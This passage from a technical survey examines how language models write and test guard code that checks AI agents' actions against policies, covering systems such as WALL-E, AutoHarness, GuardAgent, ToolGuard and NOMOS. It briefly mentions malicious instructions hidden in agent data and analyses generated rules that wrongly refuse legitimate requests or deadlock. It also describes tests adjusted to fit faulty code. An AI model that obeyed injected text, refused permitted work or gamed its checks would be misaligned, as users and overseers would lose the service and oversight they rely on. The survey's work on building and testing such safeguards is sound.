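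A program can also compare two versions of a policy. Zhan and colleagues accept an automatic update only if it keeps or widens every old deny condition and each old guard follows from a new one. The new guard might, for example, have a shorter time limit or a smaller list of accepted sensors. The researchers asked language models for 12 updates that tightened the front-door policy and 12 that loosened it. The models complied with all 24 requests, and the comparison accepted all 12 tightened versions and rejected all 12 loosened ones. No program can make this comparison reliably for arbitrary Python functions. The comparison also protects only against loosening. An update that added an impossible condition would count as tighter, and the door would never open.

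#### How well models write the data

Zhan and colleagues had six model configurations translate five written policies into this format. Of the 30 results, 28 passed an automatic check on the first attempt. Llama 3.3 70B produced the other two, which left out a required lease condition, and corrected them when given the error. All 30 final policies were equivalent to the reference versions.

The same models did much worse when they had to apply a policy themselves. With the full front-door policy in its instructions, Mistral Small 24B opened the door in 88% of the cases where the policy forbade it. Yet it translated all five policies correctly, in a few seconds each. This is good evidence for using a model to write a checker rather than to act as one, at least for small models.

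The gap might be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the translation task was easy because the models received the list of valid fields and clearly stated rules. Second, some of the forbidden cases were near misses, such as a sensor recorded as "Phone" instead of "phone". When the models applied the full policy themselves, they accepted 69% of values that differed only in capitalization, but 14% of values that were clearly different. Many people would also treat "Phone" as harmless, although a checker should require an exact match by default.

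#### What the fixed format cannot express

The seven operators can express only part of Rule 8. They can check for a nearby table by testing whether the list of nearby objects includes "table". But they can't express "at least two" or look up a recipe by the tool's name, so a developer would have to write a separate policy for each tool and list every sufficient quantity of wood.

A policy also can't join conditions on different fields with "or". To enforce an airline's cancellation rule with alternative conditions, a developer would need another program to combine them into a single field. That program would contain the actual rule and need the same testing as any other checker.

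The fixed format is therefore a good choice for high-stakes rules that amount to a list of requirements, such as permissions. Python is better when a rule involves arithmetic, lookups or alternatives. The two also combine well, as in Rule 8, where the function stays the same while the recipes it reads change from one world to the next.

### Writing the code once or for every request

Zhou and colleagues, Lou and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues all have the model write a checker in advance and then reuse it. *Guard Agent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model write a new program for every request. The system, GuardAgent, receives the safety rules, the user's request and a log of what the guarded agent did. It writes a plan and turns it into Python, using similar past cases as examples for both steps, and then runs the code.

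One of their tests involved an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing code that searches hospital databases. Physicians, nurses and administrators may each see different databases and columns. For this test, GuardAgent's programs follow a simple pattern, which looks like this in shortened form:

```python
allowed = {"allergy": ["patientunitstayid", "drugname"]}
needed = {"medication": ["patientunitstayid", "drugname"]}
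denied, missing = check_access(allowed, needed)
```

A person wrote `check_access` in advance. It is deterministic and reliably reports any column that is in `needed` but not in `allowed`. The model fills in the two lists, which may vary between runs. It copies `allowed` from the access rules and works out `needed` by reading the guarded agent's code. If it overlooks a database in that code, `check_access` has nothing to compare and grants access.

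Xiang and colleagues compared GuardAgent with a model that judged each request directly, without writing code. Their other test covered a web-browsing agent with six rules, such as a ban on car rental for users without a driver's license. With GPT-4 as the model in both methods, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Test | Method | Violations missed | Legitimate requests refused |
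|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital access | Direct judgment | 0 of 162 | 8 of 154 |
| Hospital access | GuardAgent | 4 of 162 | 0 of 154 |
| Web browsing | Direct judgment | 35 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Web browsing | GuardAgent | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Writing code helped in the web test, but GuardAgent still missed a fifth of the violations. Before it can check a user's details, the model has to match the request to a rule. For the rule on films, music and video, every miss happened because the model failed to do this. In the hospital test, code eliminated the wrong refusals but led to a few missed violations. It also produced better explanations. GuardAgent correctly identified everything the user wasn't allowed to see in 97.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 67.9% for direct judgment.

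*GuardAgent* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that without the prepared functions and examples, the model had to write everything itself in the hospital test, and 29 of its 316 programs didn't run at first. Most of these failed because they used undefined names or mixed up data types, and automatic debugging fixed only nine. Such errors hold up users when a model writes a checker for each request, whereas a developer can find them before anyone uses a checker written in advance.

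Generating code for each request is also slow. GuardAgent took about 45 seconds to check a hospital request with GPT-4, longer than the 32 seconds the hospital agent took to answer it. Newer models would probably be faster, but a stored rule needs no model. Edge Skillguard evaluates its seven front-door conditions in about 14 microseconds, or about one millisecond including the messages between programs.

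A checker that a model writes in advance also has a security advantage, because it is finished before any untrusted request arrives. GuardAgent's code depends on the user's request and the agent's log, so misleading text in either could influence the code meant to catch it.

Nobody reads per-request code before it runs, either. The 2024 paper gives a rule that unvaccinated users can't book flights, but the condition printed next to it requires the user's vaccination field to be false. A program that followed this condition would turn away vaccinated travelers. This may be only a typo in the paper, since GuardAgent did well on the flight rule. But a reviewer could catch this kind of mistake once in a stored checker, and would have no chance to catch it in a program that exists for a few seconds.

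The main argument for per-request code is that an operator can change a rule in plain English and have it apply to the next request. It also suits actions that don't arrive as structured records, like the hospital agent's programs. Even for those programs, part of the check could be permanent. The hospital agent opens databases with a function called `LoadDB`, which a developer could change to check the user's role before it loads anything.

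### Raw dictionaries or typed state

The published WALL-E functions receive the state and action as Python dictionaries, which have no fixed structure. The model has to infer the key names and value types from a few samples, and a wrong guess may not cause a visible failure.

For example, the Mars functions read the action's name from "action_name", while the ALFWorld functions read it from "name". Some Mars functions, including the published Rule 8, use `action.get("action_name")`, which returns `None` when the field is missing. If a developer passed one of these functions actions in the ALFWorld format, it would accept all of them, because none would match "make". Rule 7 uses `action['action_name']`, so it would crash, which is easier to notice.

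Types can go wrong in the same way. In Mars, the nearby objects are a list of names, but the visible objects are a list of records with a type and a position. Searching the visible objects for the word "table" would always return false without an error. In the 2024 system, the function that checks for daylight reads the light level from the first entry in a list, but the sample state stores it as a single number. With that state, the function would crash whenever the agent tried to gather something.

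The developer can prevent many of these errors by declaring the structure of the state:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass
class MarsState:
    near_objects: list[str]
    inventory: dict[str, int]
```

Generated code would then refer to `state.near_objects`, and a type checker, which examines code without running it, could flag a misspelled field or a comparison between a number and text. Zwerdling and colleagues' ToolGuard gives the model a typed skeleton of this kind to fill in.

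Python doesn't enforce these declarations at runtime, so the developer also needs code that validates incoming data and catches errors such as a quantity sent as the string `"2"`. Writing the declarations and updating them when the environment changes may not be worthwhile for a short experiment in an unfamiliar game. A booking system usually has a documented structure already, so the extra work is small, and a checker that silently accepts everything could do much more damage there than in a game.

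## Testing and pruning checkers against a live environment

A generated function can look right and still block actions that would have worked. WALL-E and AutoHarness both test their functions against what happened in the environment. WALL-E discards functions that make mistakes, while AutoHarness has a language model rewrite them.

### Discarding rules that block successful actions

Zhou and colleagues test each function on transitions that the agent has already recorded. They count a verdict only when the rule is "active", which for a rule about failures means that the function returned false. If it returned false for an action that in fact succeeded, they remove the rule. For such rules, the test comes down to this:

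```python
def survives(rule, transitions, graph):
    for t in transitions:
        feedback, success, suggestion = rule(t["state"], t["action"], graph)
        if not success and t["succeeded"]:
            return False
    return True
```

The test removes a rule that wrongly rejects even one action, but never penalizes a rule for missing a violation. This makes sense when rules run together, since one may catch a violation that another misses. But a rule whose code misspells the action's name accepts everything, so it also passes.

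The test can only check functions against actions the agent has already tried. The published Mars function that rejects every table probably survived because the transitions used for testing contained no successful table placement, since a single one would have removed it.

A lucky success can remove a rule that is usually right. For example, one lucky attempt to gather resources at night in Mars would delete a rule against it. Removing the rule is reasonable for a checker that blocks actions, although the agent loses a useful warning.

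The filter tests the rules on the same trajectories they came from. It can catch mistakes made in translating the rules to code, and rules that fit only part of the record. It's less likely to catch a rule that fits the whole record by coincidence, so a developer with enough data should set some transitions aside for testing.

### Keeping the rules that correct the most mistakes

Rules that pass the first filter may still be redundant or never reject anything. WALL-E's second filter keeps a small set of rules that together correct as many of the world model's wrong predictions as possible. This is a maximum coverage problem, which Zhou and colleagues write as follows:

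maximize Σⱼ yⱼ − λ Σᵢ xᵢ

subject to yⱼ ≤ Σᵢ xᵢ aᵢⱼ for every j

- xᵢ is 1 if the set includes rule i, and 0 otherwise.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if rule i corrects wrong prediction j, and 0 otherwise.
- yⱼ is 1 if prediction j counts as corrected. The constraint allows this only if at least one rule in the set corrects it.
- λ is a small charge for each rule, so a rule that corrects nothing new lowers the total.

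To solve the problem, a greedy algorithm adds whichever rule corrects the most remaining mistakes, and repeats this until no rule corrects any more. Suppose the world model made these six wrong predictions:

| | Action | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a wood pickaxe with no table nearby | Success | Failure |
| 2 | Make a wood sword with no table nearby | Success | Failure |
| 3 | Make a stone pickaxe at a table, without stone | Success | Failure |
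| 4 | Mine iron with a wood pickaxe | Success | Failure |
| 5 | Mine iron without a pickaxe | Success | Failure |
| 6 | Place a table with two pieces of wood | Failure | Success |

Four rules have passed the first filter. The last three columns show how many remaining mistakes each rule would correct in each round:

| Rule | Corrects | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Making a tool fails without a table nearby | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
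| B. Making a tool fails without a table nearby or without the materials | 1, 2, 3 | **3** | – | – |
| C. Mining iron fails without a stone pickaxe or better | 4, 5 | 2 | **2** | – |
| D. Mining a plant fails | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm selects B, then C, for a total of five corrected predictions minus 2λ. It then stops because adding A would subtract another λ without correcting any more predictions.

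None of the rules can correct the sixth prediction, where the world model predicted failure but the action succeeded. This is because a rule about failures can only override a prediction of success.

Rule D may well be true, but the algorithm drops it because the world model made no mistakes about plants. A developer who wants checkers that work without a world model should instead count every failed action in the record, whether or not a model predicted it correctly.

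The second filter also removes rules that never rejected anything in the record, such as the function with the misspelled action name. These rules pass the first filter without any evidence in their favor, and some might block good actions later.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the smallest set of rules, but if it runs until no remaining rule corrects another mistake, the selected rules correct every mistake that the full set could.

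The published Mars rules include close equivalents of both A and B. A single run of the algorithm could not have kept both, because B rejects everything that A rejects. The published list may combine rules from several rounds of learning or several worlds.

### What pruning contributes

WALL-E 2.0 replaces the penalty λ with a fixed limit on the number of rules. Zhou and colleagues tested several limits in Mars and tried skipping the pruning stage. The score in the last column combines success rates for individual achievements and gives more weight to rare ones.

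| Rules used | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None, agent alone | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| All rules, without pruning | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| Pruned, at most 1 | 4.3 | 8.1% |
| Pruned, at most 3 | 5.7 | 9.5% |
| Pruned, at most 5 | 6.2 | 12.8% |
| Pruned, no limit (6 rules) | 6.7 | 15.3% |

Without pruning, the agent did much worse than an agent with no rules, which is strong evidence that developers should test generated checkers before using them. The agent probably did worse because one bad rule can block a whole series of achievements. For example, if a rule wrongly stops the agent from placing a table, the agent can't make any of the tools that require one, even if the other rules are correct.

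The experiment removes both filters at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. The first filter probably matters more, because an incorrect rule can stop the agent from making progress, while a correct but redundant rule only rejects actions that other rules already reject.

The results for different limits on the number of rules suggest that a few good rules provide most of the benefit. The agent does better with even one rule than with none. The difference between five rules and six is small enough that it could be due to chance, given how much rewards in Mars vary between trials.

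### How AutoHarness repairs its functions

WALL-E can only select from the functions it has. AutoHarness, which Lou and colleagues built for text games, instead shows a language model where its code went wrong and asks for a better version. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two functions:

- `is_legal_action(board, action)` returns true if the move is legal. This is the checker.
- `propose_action(board)` returns a random legal move. Its main purpose is to generate moves for training.

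Both functions receive the board as text and have to parse it. For some games, this text normally lists the available moves, but Lou and colleagues removed the lists so that the code couldn't copy them. The model still receives the game's name, a description of the game and the format for moves. For well-known games like chess, its training data presumably also included the rules.

Each round of training works as follows:

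1. The current code plays ten copies of the game in parallel, for up to 1,000 steps, and starts a new game whenever one ends.
2. Play stops if the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. A component called the critic receives up to five of the failed steps and consolidates their errors.
4. The refiner, a language model, receives the code and the errors and writes a new version.

If `propose_action` proposes an illegal move and `is_legal_action` accepts it, both functions are wrong, so the refiner rewrites both. If `is_legal_action` rejects the move, the checker is right, so the refiner rewrites only `propose_action`.

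Training ends when all the moves are legal or the time runs out.

#### Choosing which version to repair

A simple loop would always repair the latest version of the code, but that version might have a basic flaw that further repairs won't fix. AutoHarness therefore keeps earlier versions in a tree and can return to any of them. It chooses between them with Thompson sampling, following *REx*, a method for repairing code with language models. For each version, the program draws a random number from this distribution:

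Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

It then repairs the version with the highest number. h is the version's share of legal moves, and C controls the weight given to h. According to *TGPR* (2025), a later system for debugging code, N is the number of failed attempts to refine that version. Lou and colleagues set C to 1, which makes the average number drawn (1 + h) / (3 + N).

Suppose 90% of one version's moves are legal, compared with 50% of another's. Before any repair attempts, their draws average 0.63 and 0.50, so the program usually picks the better one. After one failed repair, the better version's average falls to 0.48, slightly below the other's. After five, it falls to 0.24. The program therefore moves on quickly from code it can't improve, but because the draws are random, it sometimes returns to it.

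Lou and colleagues don't compare this search with a simple loop, so it's unclear how much the tree contributes.

#### Training results

Lou and colleagues trained AutoHarness on 145 one- and two-player games from the TextArena collection. They excluded nine games in which players write free-form text, such as Mafia and Codenames. A legality check would be of little use in judging whether a message in those games is acceptable.

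The generated code reached 100% legal moves in every game, both in training and in new test games. Training took 14.5 iterations on average for the 32 games later used to evaluate play, and 19 of these took fewer than ten. Chess took 64 and Othello 62. Across all 145 games, the average was closer to ten.

The difficulty of the rules explains only part of this variation. Breakthrough, a simple board game, took 136 iterations on a small board but 9 on a large one. The number of iterations probably depends heavily on whether the model happens to find a good approach early, so a developer may need to restart the search.

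The 145 entries are variants of about 55 games, and 13 are versions of Pig, a dice game with very simple moves. AutoHarness trained separate code for every variant, so the results don't show whether a checker written for one variant would work on another.

### How well the checked agent plays

In actual play, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes a move and `is_legal_action` checks it. If the function rejects the move, the model has to try again. Lou and colleagues compared this agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family.

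In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches each, the checked agent won 56.3% of its matches against Pro and lost 38.2%. It came out ahead in 9 of the 16 games. Against Flash without a checker, it won 64.8% of matches and came out ahead in 12 games.

In 16 one-player games, with 20 matches each, the average reward was 0.745 for the checked agent, 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone. About two-thirds of the improvement over Flash alone came from just two puzzles, Peg Jump and Rush Hour. These were also the games in which Flash made the most illegal moves:

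| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone | Reward, Flash alone | Reward with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 85% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Minesweeper | 89% | 0.637 | 0.686 |

Flash also made many illegal moves in the Fifteen Puzzle and Minesweeper, but using checkers to prevent most of them helped only a little, because the model still had to find good moves. A developer can therefore expect the largest gains where illegal moves are the main reason an agent fails.

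#### Replacing the model with code

Lou and colleagues also tested a version in which `propose_action` chooses every move, without a language model during play. To train it, they changed the score that guides the search to 0 if a version of the code makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the reward at the end of the game, between 0 and 1. Training took 89.4 iterations on average, with a limit of 256.

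The code earned an average reward of 0.870 in the 16 one-player games. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, earned 0.844 with a high level of reasoning and 0.635 without reasoning. The tests with GPT-5.2 cost about $640 in total, while running the code cost almost nothing.

The code's lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning is less clear than the averages suggest. The code did better in three games, did worse in five, and tied in the other eight. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning also played each game only five times, compared with 20 for the code.

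This approach works best when a short program can play the game well. In Minesweeper, the generated code works out which cells must be safe and, if it finds none, guesses the least risky cell. Lou and colleagues didn't try the approach on two-player games, where a program would also have to account for an opponent's moves, often by searching ahead during play.

### What the 100% figure shows

Lou and colleagues tested each game with ten random seeds and 1,000 steps per seed, for a total of 10,000 steps. Even if no illegal moves occur in 10,000 steps, the true error rate could be above zero. If each step had a probability p of an illegal move, the probability of seeing none would be:

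(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003. The result is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 0.03%, or about one illegal move in 3,300, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chess player who makes 40 moves in a game would have about a 1.2% chance of making at least one illegal move.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. Successive positions in a game resemble each other, so 10,000 steps provide somewhat less evidence than 10,000 unrelated positions. Pooling all 145 games gives a much lower limit of about 0.0002%, but it applies only to the average across games. Thousands of correct moves in Pig could easily mask a rare error in chess.

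#### Illegal moves when a language model plays

A larger problem is that the test appears to use moves from the generated code. A language model reaches different positions and makes different mistakes. When Flash proposed the moves, the share of legal moves fell below 100% in 7 of the 16 one-player games, even with the checker:

| Game | Flash alone | Flash with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.70% | 96.59% |
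| Rush Hour | 82.17% | 97.24% |
| Peg Jump | 67.97% | 98.25% |
| Sokoban | 91.89% | 98.48% |
| Lights Out | 100.00% | 99.76% |
| Bandit | 99.76% | 99.77% |
| 2048 | 96.57% | 99.86% |

The checker still raised the average share of legal moves across all 16 games from 94.1% to 99.4%. But these results contradict the abstract, where Lou and colleagues write that the harness "prevents all illegal moves" in the 145 games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, 3.4% of moves were illegal, more than 100 times the limit calculated above.

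There are at least two possible explanations. The first is that `is_legal_action` accepts some illegal moves that `propose_action` never makes. Training would not reveal this, because it tests the checker only on moves that `propose_action` generates. If that function never generates a move that slides a tile off the edge of the board, for example, training won't show whether the checker would stop a model from making that move.

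The second is that the checker rejects the move, but the model keeps proposing it until the program gives up and submits it anyway. Lou and colleagues don't state how many retries they allow. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes this repetition as a known problem for language models that play games. It also cites earlier experiments on tool calls and program repair, in which a record of a failed action made small models more likely to repeat it.

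The first explanation requires a better checker, and the second requires a better way to handle rejections. A log of the checker's verdicts would distinguish them, because the checker would be at fault if it had accepted the illegal moves.

### Whether anything penalizes a wrong refusal

Neither training nor the 100% figure appears to penalize `is_legal_action` for rejecting a legal move. The refiner receives examples only when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. If `propose_action` makes a legal move that `is_legal_action` would have rejected, play continues. The test measures the share of moves that were legal, so the result doesn't depend on how many other legal moves the checker would have blocked.

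In principle, a checker that rejected every move could therefore reach 100%, as long as `propose_action` made only legal moves. The one indirect safeguard applies when `propose_action` uses `is_legal_action` to filter its own candidates. A checker that rejects everything would then leave `propose_action` with no move to make, and the resulting crash would count as an error. This safeguard would not catch a checker that rejects only some legal moves.

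WALL-E's filters have almost the opposite gap:

| Checker's verdict | Result in the environment | WALL-E | AutoHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Success | No effect | No effect |
| Accept | Failure | The rule stays but gets no credit | The refiner rewrites both functions |
| Reject | Failure | The rule gets credit if the world model was wrong | The refiner rewrites `propose_action` |
| Reject | Success | The filter removes the rule | No stated effect |

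The game results are some evidence that AutoHarness's checkers don't often reject legal moves. An agent that could make only a few of its legal moves would be unlikely to beat a larger model in most two-player games. But a checker could reject an uncommon type of move without affecting the results much.

Castling in chess is a plausible example. A player may castle only if the king and the rook involved have not moved before, which the current board doesn't show. The observation that Lou and colleagues print contains the board but no list of earlier moves, although it comes from the start of a game, when there are none to list. If later observations also leave out earlier moves, `is_legal_action` can't determine whether castling is legal. The easiest way to reach 100% would then be to reject castling every time, which wouldn't count as a mistake in training or testing.

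With little extra work, a developer could measure how often a checker rejects legal moves. TextArena's chess game normally lists every legal move, including the 20 available in the opening position. The developer could hide these lists from the generated code and use them to test it. Running `is_legal_action` on each listed move and on a sample of unlisted ones would reveal any legal moves the checker rejects and any illegal moves in the sample that it accepts.

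If a game has no such list, the developer can test some of the rejected moves in a copy of the game. AutoHarness's training seems to do part of this already, since it can establish that a rejected move was illegal only by trying it. The refiner would just need to receive the cases where a rejected move turned out to be legal.

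## Testing checkers when there is only a written policy

Trying an action in a copy of the environment can't show whether a policy allows it, because a permissive tool will also carry out forbidden actions. Developers therefore need other evidence that a checker is correct. Some generate tests from the policy. Others look for rules that could never work, replay the rules over recorded conversations, or try to prove that the code meets a formal specification.

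### Generating tests from the policy

ToolGuard's mapper lists the policy items that apply to each tool, with examples of requests that comply with or violate each item. Zwerdling and colleagues turn this list into Python in three steps:

1. An ordinary program reads the tools' technical specification and writes a typed skeleton. It defines the data types, the signature of each tool and an empty function for each guard. For the airline domain, the skeleton is over 800 lines long.
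2. A language model turns each example into a test.
3. A language model fills in the empty functions. A type checker and the tests look for errors, and the model rewrites the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

A guard can read the arguments of the tool call and the conversation so far, and it can call other tools that only look up data. Tests shouldn't depend on a live database, so the model invents responses for these lookups. To test a rule about seat availability, for instance, a customer might request three economy seats on a flight that has two left. A simplified version of the test could look like this:

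```python
def test_not_enough_seats():
    def get_flight(number):
        return {"available_seats": {"economy": 2}}
    call = {"flight": "AB123", "cabin": "economy", "passengers": 3}
    with pytest.raises(PolicyViolationException):
        guard_booking(call, history=[], get_flight=get_flight)
```

The test passes only if the guard raises the exception that ToolGuard uses to report a violation.

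Each test covers a single policy item, which makes the task easier for weaker models, but no test checks how the items work together. If the mapper wrongly splits two alternatives into separate requirements, both functions can pass all their tests while the complete guard refuses customers who meet only one of the alternatives.

Passing a test also shows only that the code handles the example tested. ToolGuard's PyPI page includes a toy policy that forbids adding two numbers whose product is 365, and gives 5 and 73 as an example. A guard that checked only for those two numbers would pass a test based on that example but wrongly allow 1 and 365.

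#### Results on hand-written tests

The 61 tests that Zwerdling and colleagues wrote by hand cover the six airline tools that change data, with 36 violations and 25 compliant requests. The table shows the share of tests passed for the worst tool, the best tool and the average tool:

| Model writing the code | Policy mapping | Worst | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | By hand | 54% | 100% | 82% |
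| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | By hand | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | By hand | 0% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | By hand | 0% | 61% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | By GPT-4o | 54% | 100% | 75% |

Even the best model wrote a guard that failed almost half the tests for one tool. All of these models are now old, and the large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests that newer ones would do better.

Tests of compliant requests failed more often than tests of violations. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to hallucinated code, which crashes the guard before it finishes. A violation test that accepts any exception passes when the guard crashes, even though the guard never checked the policy. The test above avoids this by requiring the specific exception.

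#### Why generated tests share the code's mistakes

Suppose a model misreads "within 24 hours of booking" as "within 24 hours of departure" when writing both a guard and its tests. It might write an example in which a customer cancels ten hours before departure, and label it compliant. The guard would accept the cancellation and the test would pass, even though both use the wrong rule.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured a related problem in ordinary programming tasks. They collected faulty Python programs from five language models and had the same models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught about 25%.

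The two sets of tests executed similar shares of the code, so a developer can't use code coverage to tell them apart. The difference probably comes from the expected answers. Tests written after the code often reached the faulty behavior but didn't report it correctly. Prompting the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't eliminate the difference.

ToolGuard uses the better order because its examples exist before the code. The tests still aren't independent, since the examples may already contain the misreading. The 25% figure isn't a good estimate for policy checkers because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to detect and didn't try having a different model write the tests. The hard faults may explain the low figure as much as shared misreadings do.

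Tests can also lose their independence when a system adjusts them to fit the code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that translates access policies into Rego, a language for writing such rules. To test whether a rule allows a legitimate request, the system reads the conditions in the generated rule and adds any missing values to the request. If the rule wrongly requires the user to be a manager, the system can make the test user a manager, and the test passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test generation from policy generation for this reason.

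The most reliable remedy is to have someone who knows the policy review the examples before a model writes any code. A mistake about whether a customer who booked 18 hours ago may cancel is easier to spot in an example than in 800 lines of Python. But a developer can easily skip this review. According to *Policies (Beta)*, a documentation page for the agent-building tool Langflow, the tool's ToolGuard component has a "Generate" mode that runs the whole process and a "Guard" mode that reuses the saved code. To review the examples, a developer has to find them in the project folder.

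### Finding rules that can never work

A program can detect some errors in generated rules without tests. NOMOS, built by Yu and colleagues, can detect these errors because its rules are data. A person first prepares a fixed vocabulary of conditions, 34 across the airline, retail and telecom domains. Each condition comes with code that evaluates it, a list of the tools that can satisfy or clear it, and a list of the arguments it reads.

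A language model then reads the policy and proposes rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". This form is fixed because, in earlier experiments with free-form rules, the model sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case. The model reads each policy five times, and a rule is kept only if it appears in a majority of the readings.

Before the vote, a program checks every candidate. Slightly simplified, the algorithm works like this:

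```python
def resolve(condition, guarded, tools, writes):
    if condition not in VOCABULARY:
        return "reject"
    enabling = ENABLE[condition]
    if enabling and not enabling & set(tools):
        return "reject"
    guarded = guarded & set(tools)
    if condition == "not_confirmed":
        guarded = guarded & writes
    if READS[condition]:
        guarded = {t for t in guarded if READS[condition] & tools[t]}
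    guarded = guarded - enabling
    return guarded or "reject"
```

Here `guarded` is the set of tools that the rule would block, `tools` maps each tool's name to its arguments, and `writes` contains the tools that change data.

#### The authentication rule, step by step

The algorithm repairs the retail rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer:

1. The condition is in the vocabulary, so the candidate passes the first test.
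2. Two tools can authenticate a customer, `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. Both exist in the retail domain, so it's possible to satisfy the rule.
3. The condition has nothing to do with confirmation and reads no arguments, so the next two filters change nothing.
4. The second-to-last line removes the two lookup tools from the blocked set.

The final rule blocks ten tools until the agent has looked up the customer.

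In the airline domain, the same condition fails the second test because no airline tool authenticates anyone. A larger model also produced a rule with this defect, and that rule covered all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call.

#### How common the defects are

The program found these structural defects among 79 candidates for the airline domain and 53 for retail:

| Defect | Example or effect | Airline | Retail |
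|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation for lookups | The customer has to approve a flight status check | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong argument | The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Impossible condition | No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| No specific tools | The rule names "all tools" when it should apply to only a few | 11 | 2 |
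| **Total** | | **29** | **7** |

The program repairs deadlocks and unnecessary confirmations by removing tools from the rule. It also removes tools that lack the necessary argument, and rejects the candidate if no tool remains. It rejects candidates with either of the other two kinds of defect outright.

Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained, mostly because duplicates were merged, not because the model got the other rules wrong. The model had read each policy five times, which produced 42 duplicates in the airline domain and 45 in retail.

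When a rule checks the wrong argument, the effect depends on how the developer handles missing data. In the airline and retail domains, the affected rules would block a tool permanently. Yu and colleagues found the opposite effect in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. One condition checked an argument called `recipient`, but the model also attached it to an email tool whose argument is called `recipients`. The rule never found a recipient to check, so it accepted every email.

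#### What happens without the checks

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues collected new candidates and turned the checks off. They got 14 airline rules, 8 of which couldn't function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which couldn't. One of the retail rules was the authentication deadlock. With all the checks on, every remaining rule could function.

The last result is close to guaranteed, because the checks remove the same defects that define a rule as unable to function. The results without checks are more informative, although they come from two policies and a fairly small model with 26 billion parameters. The larger model made fewer such mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates read a wrong argument, and one of its final rules was the impossible authentication rule.

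These checks don't work on arbitrary Python functions, because a program can't always determine which calls a function would reject. But a developer can test for the most damaging defect by giving the checker the state of a new conversation and confirming that it accepts a call to at least one tool that authenticates the customer.

#### What the checks miss

The algorithm examines one rule at a time, so two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

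A rule can also work exactly as written but apply too broadly. The airline policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights. But the same tool also changes the cabin, and the policy lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights, so the rule blocks legitimate upgrades. It passes every static check because the condition, tool and argument all exist and fit together.

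Yu and colleagues' hand-written reference rules contain the same mistake, so a comparison with them wouldn't reveal it either. Reference rules written independently of the model don't help much if the person writing them misreads the policy in the same way.

### Looking for dropped qualifiers

Models also make rules too broad by leaving out a few words of the policy. Take the sentence "Patients may view their own prescriptions". A model might translate it into this Rego rule:

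```rego
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "patient"
    input.action == "view"
    input.resource.type == "prescription"
}
```

The rule compiles and passes a linter, which checks for common coding mistakes, but it lets every patient view everyone's prescriptions because it lacks the condition `input.resource.owner == input.subject.id`.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy add two simple checks for such omissions. If the original sentence contains a phrase like "their own records", the program looks for a condition on the owner. If it contains a status such as "pending" or "in transit", the program looks for a condition on the status. When the condition is missing, the program reports the error to the model, which tries again.

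They compared their system with a single prompt to the same model. Both produced Rego code for 77 policies, and these contained three kinds of rule that are easy to get wrong:

| Required part of the rule | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on ownership | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Condition on status | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Active rule that denies the action | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The last row covers policies that prohibit something. For these, the model often wrote only that access is denied by default, which isn't a prohibition because another rule can still grant access.

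The numbers are small, and the perfect scores on ownership and status are unsurprising because the system repeatedly prompts for the same conditions that the evaluation looks for. A condition can also be present but wrong. Still, the checks take little compute and compare the code with the original text, which compilers and linters don't do. Their main weakness is that they recognize only certain phrases, so they would miss a model dropping "during business hours", a condition Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to cover later.

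The full system produced code that compiled and passed its linter and tests for 50.3% of the 372 policies, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Much of this gap arises because the single prompt returned no code for 295 policies. On the 77 policies that both attempted, the full system succeeded on 90.9% and the single prompt on 74.0%. The system also adjusts the tests to fit its rules, so these figures don't show that the rules have the right meaning.

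### Replaying rules over recorded conversations

A developer can often detect a rule that refuses legitimate work by running it on past conversations. Yu and colleagues recorded an agent working without any checks and kept the runs that the benchmark scored as successful. They ran NOMOS's rules on every tool call in these runs and flagged each case where a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a particular tool.

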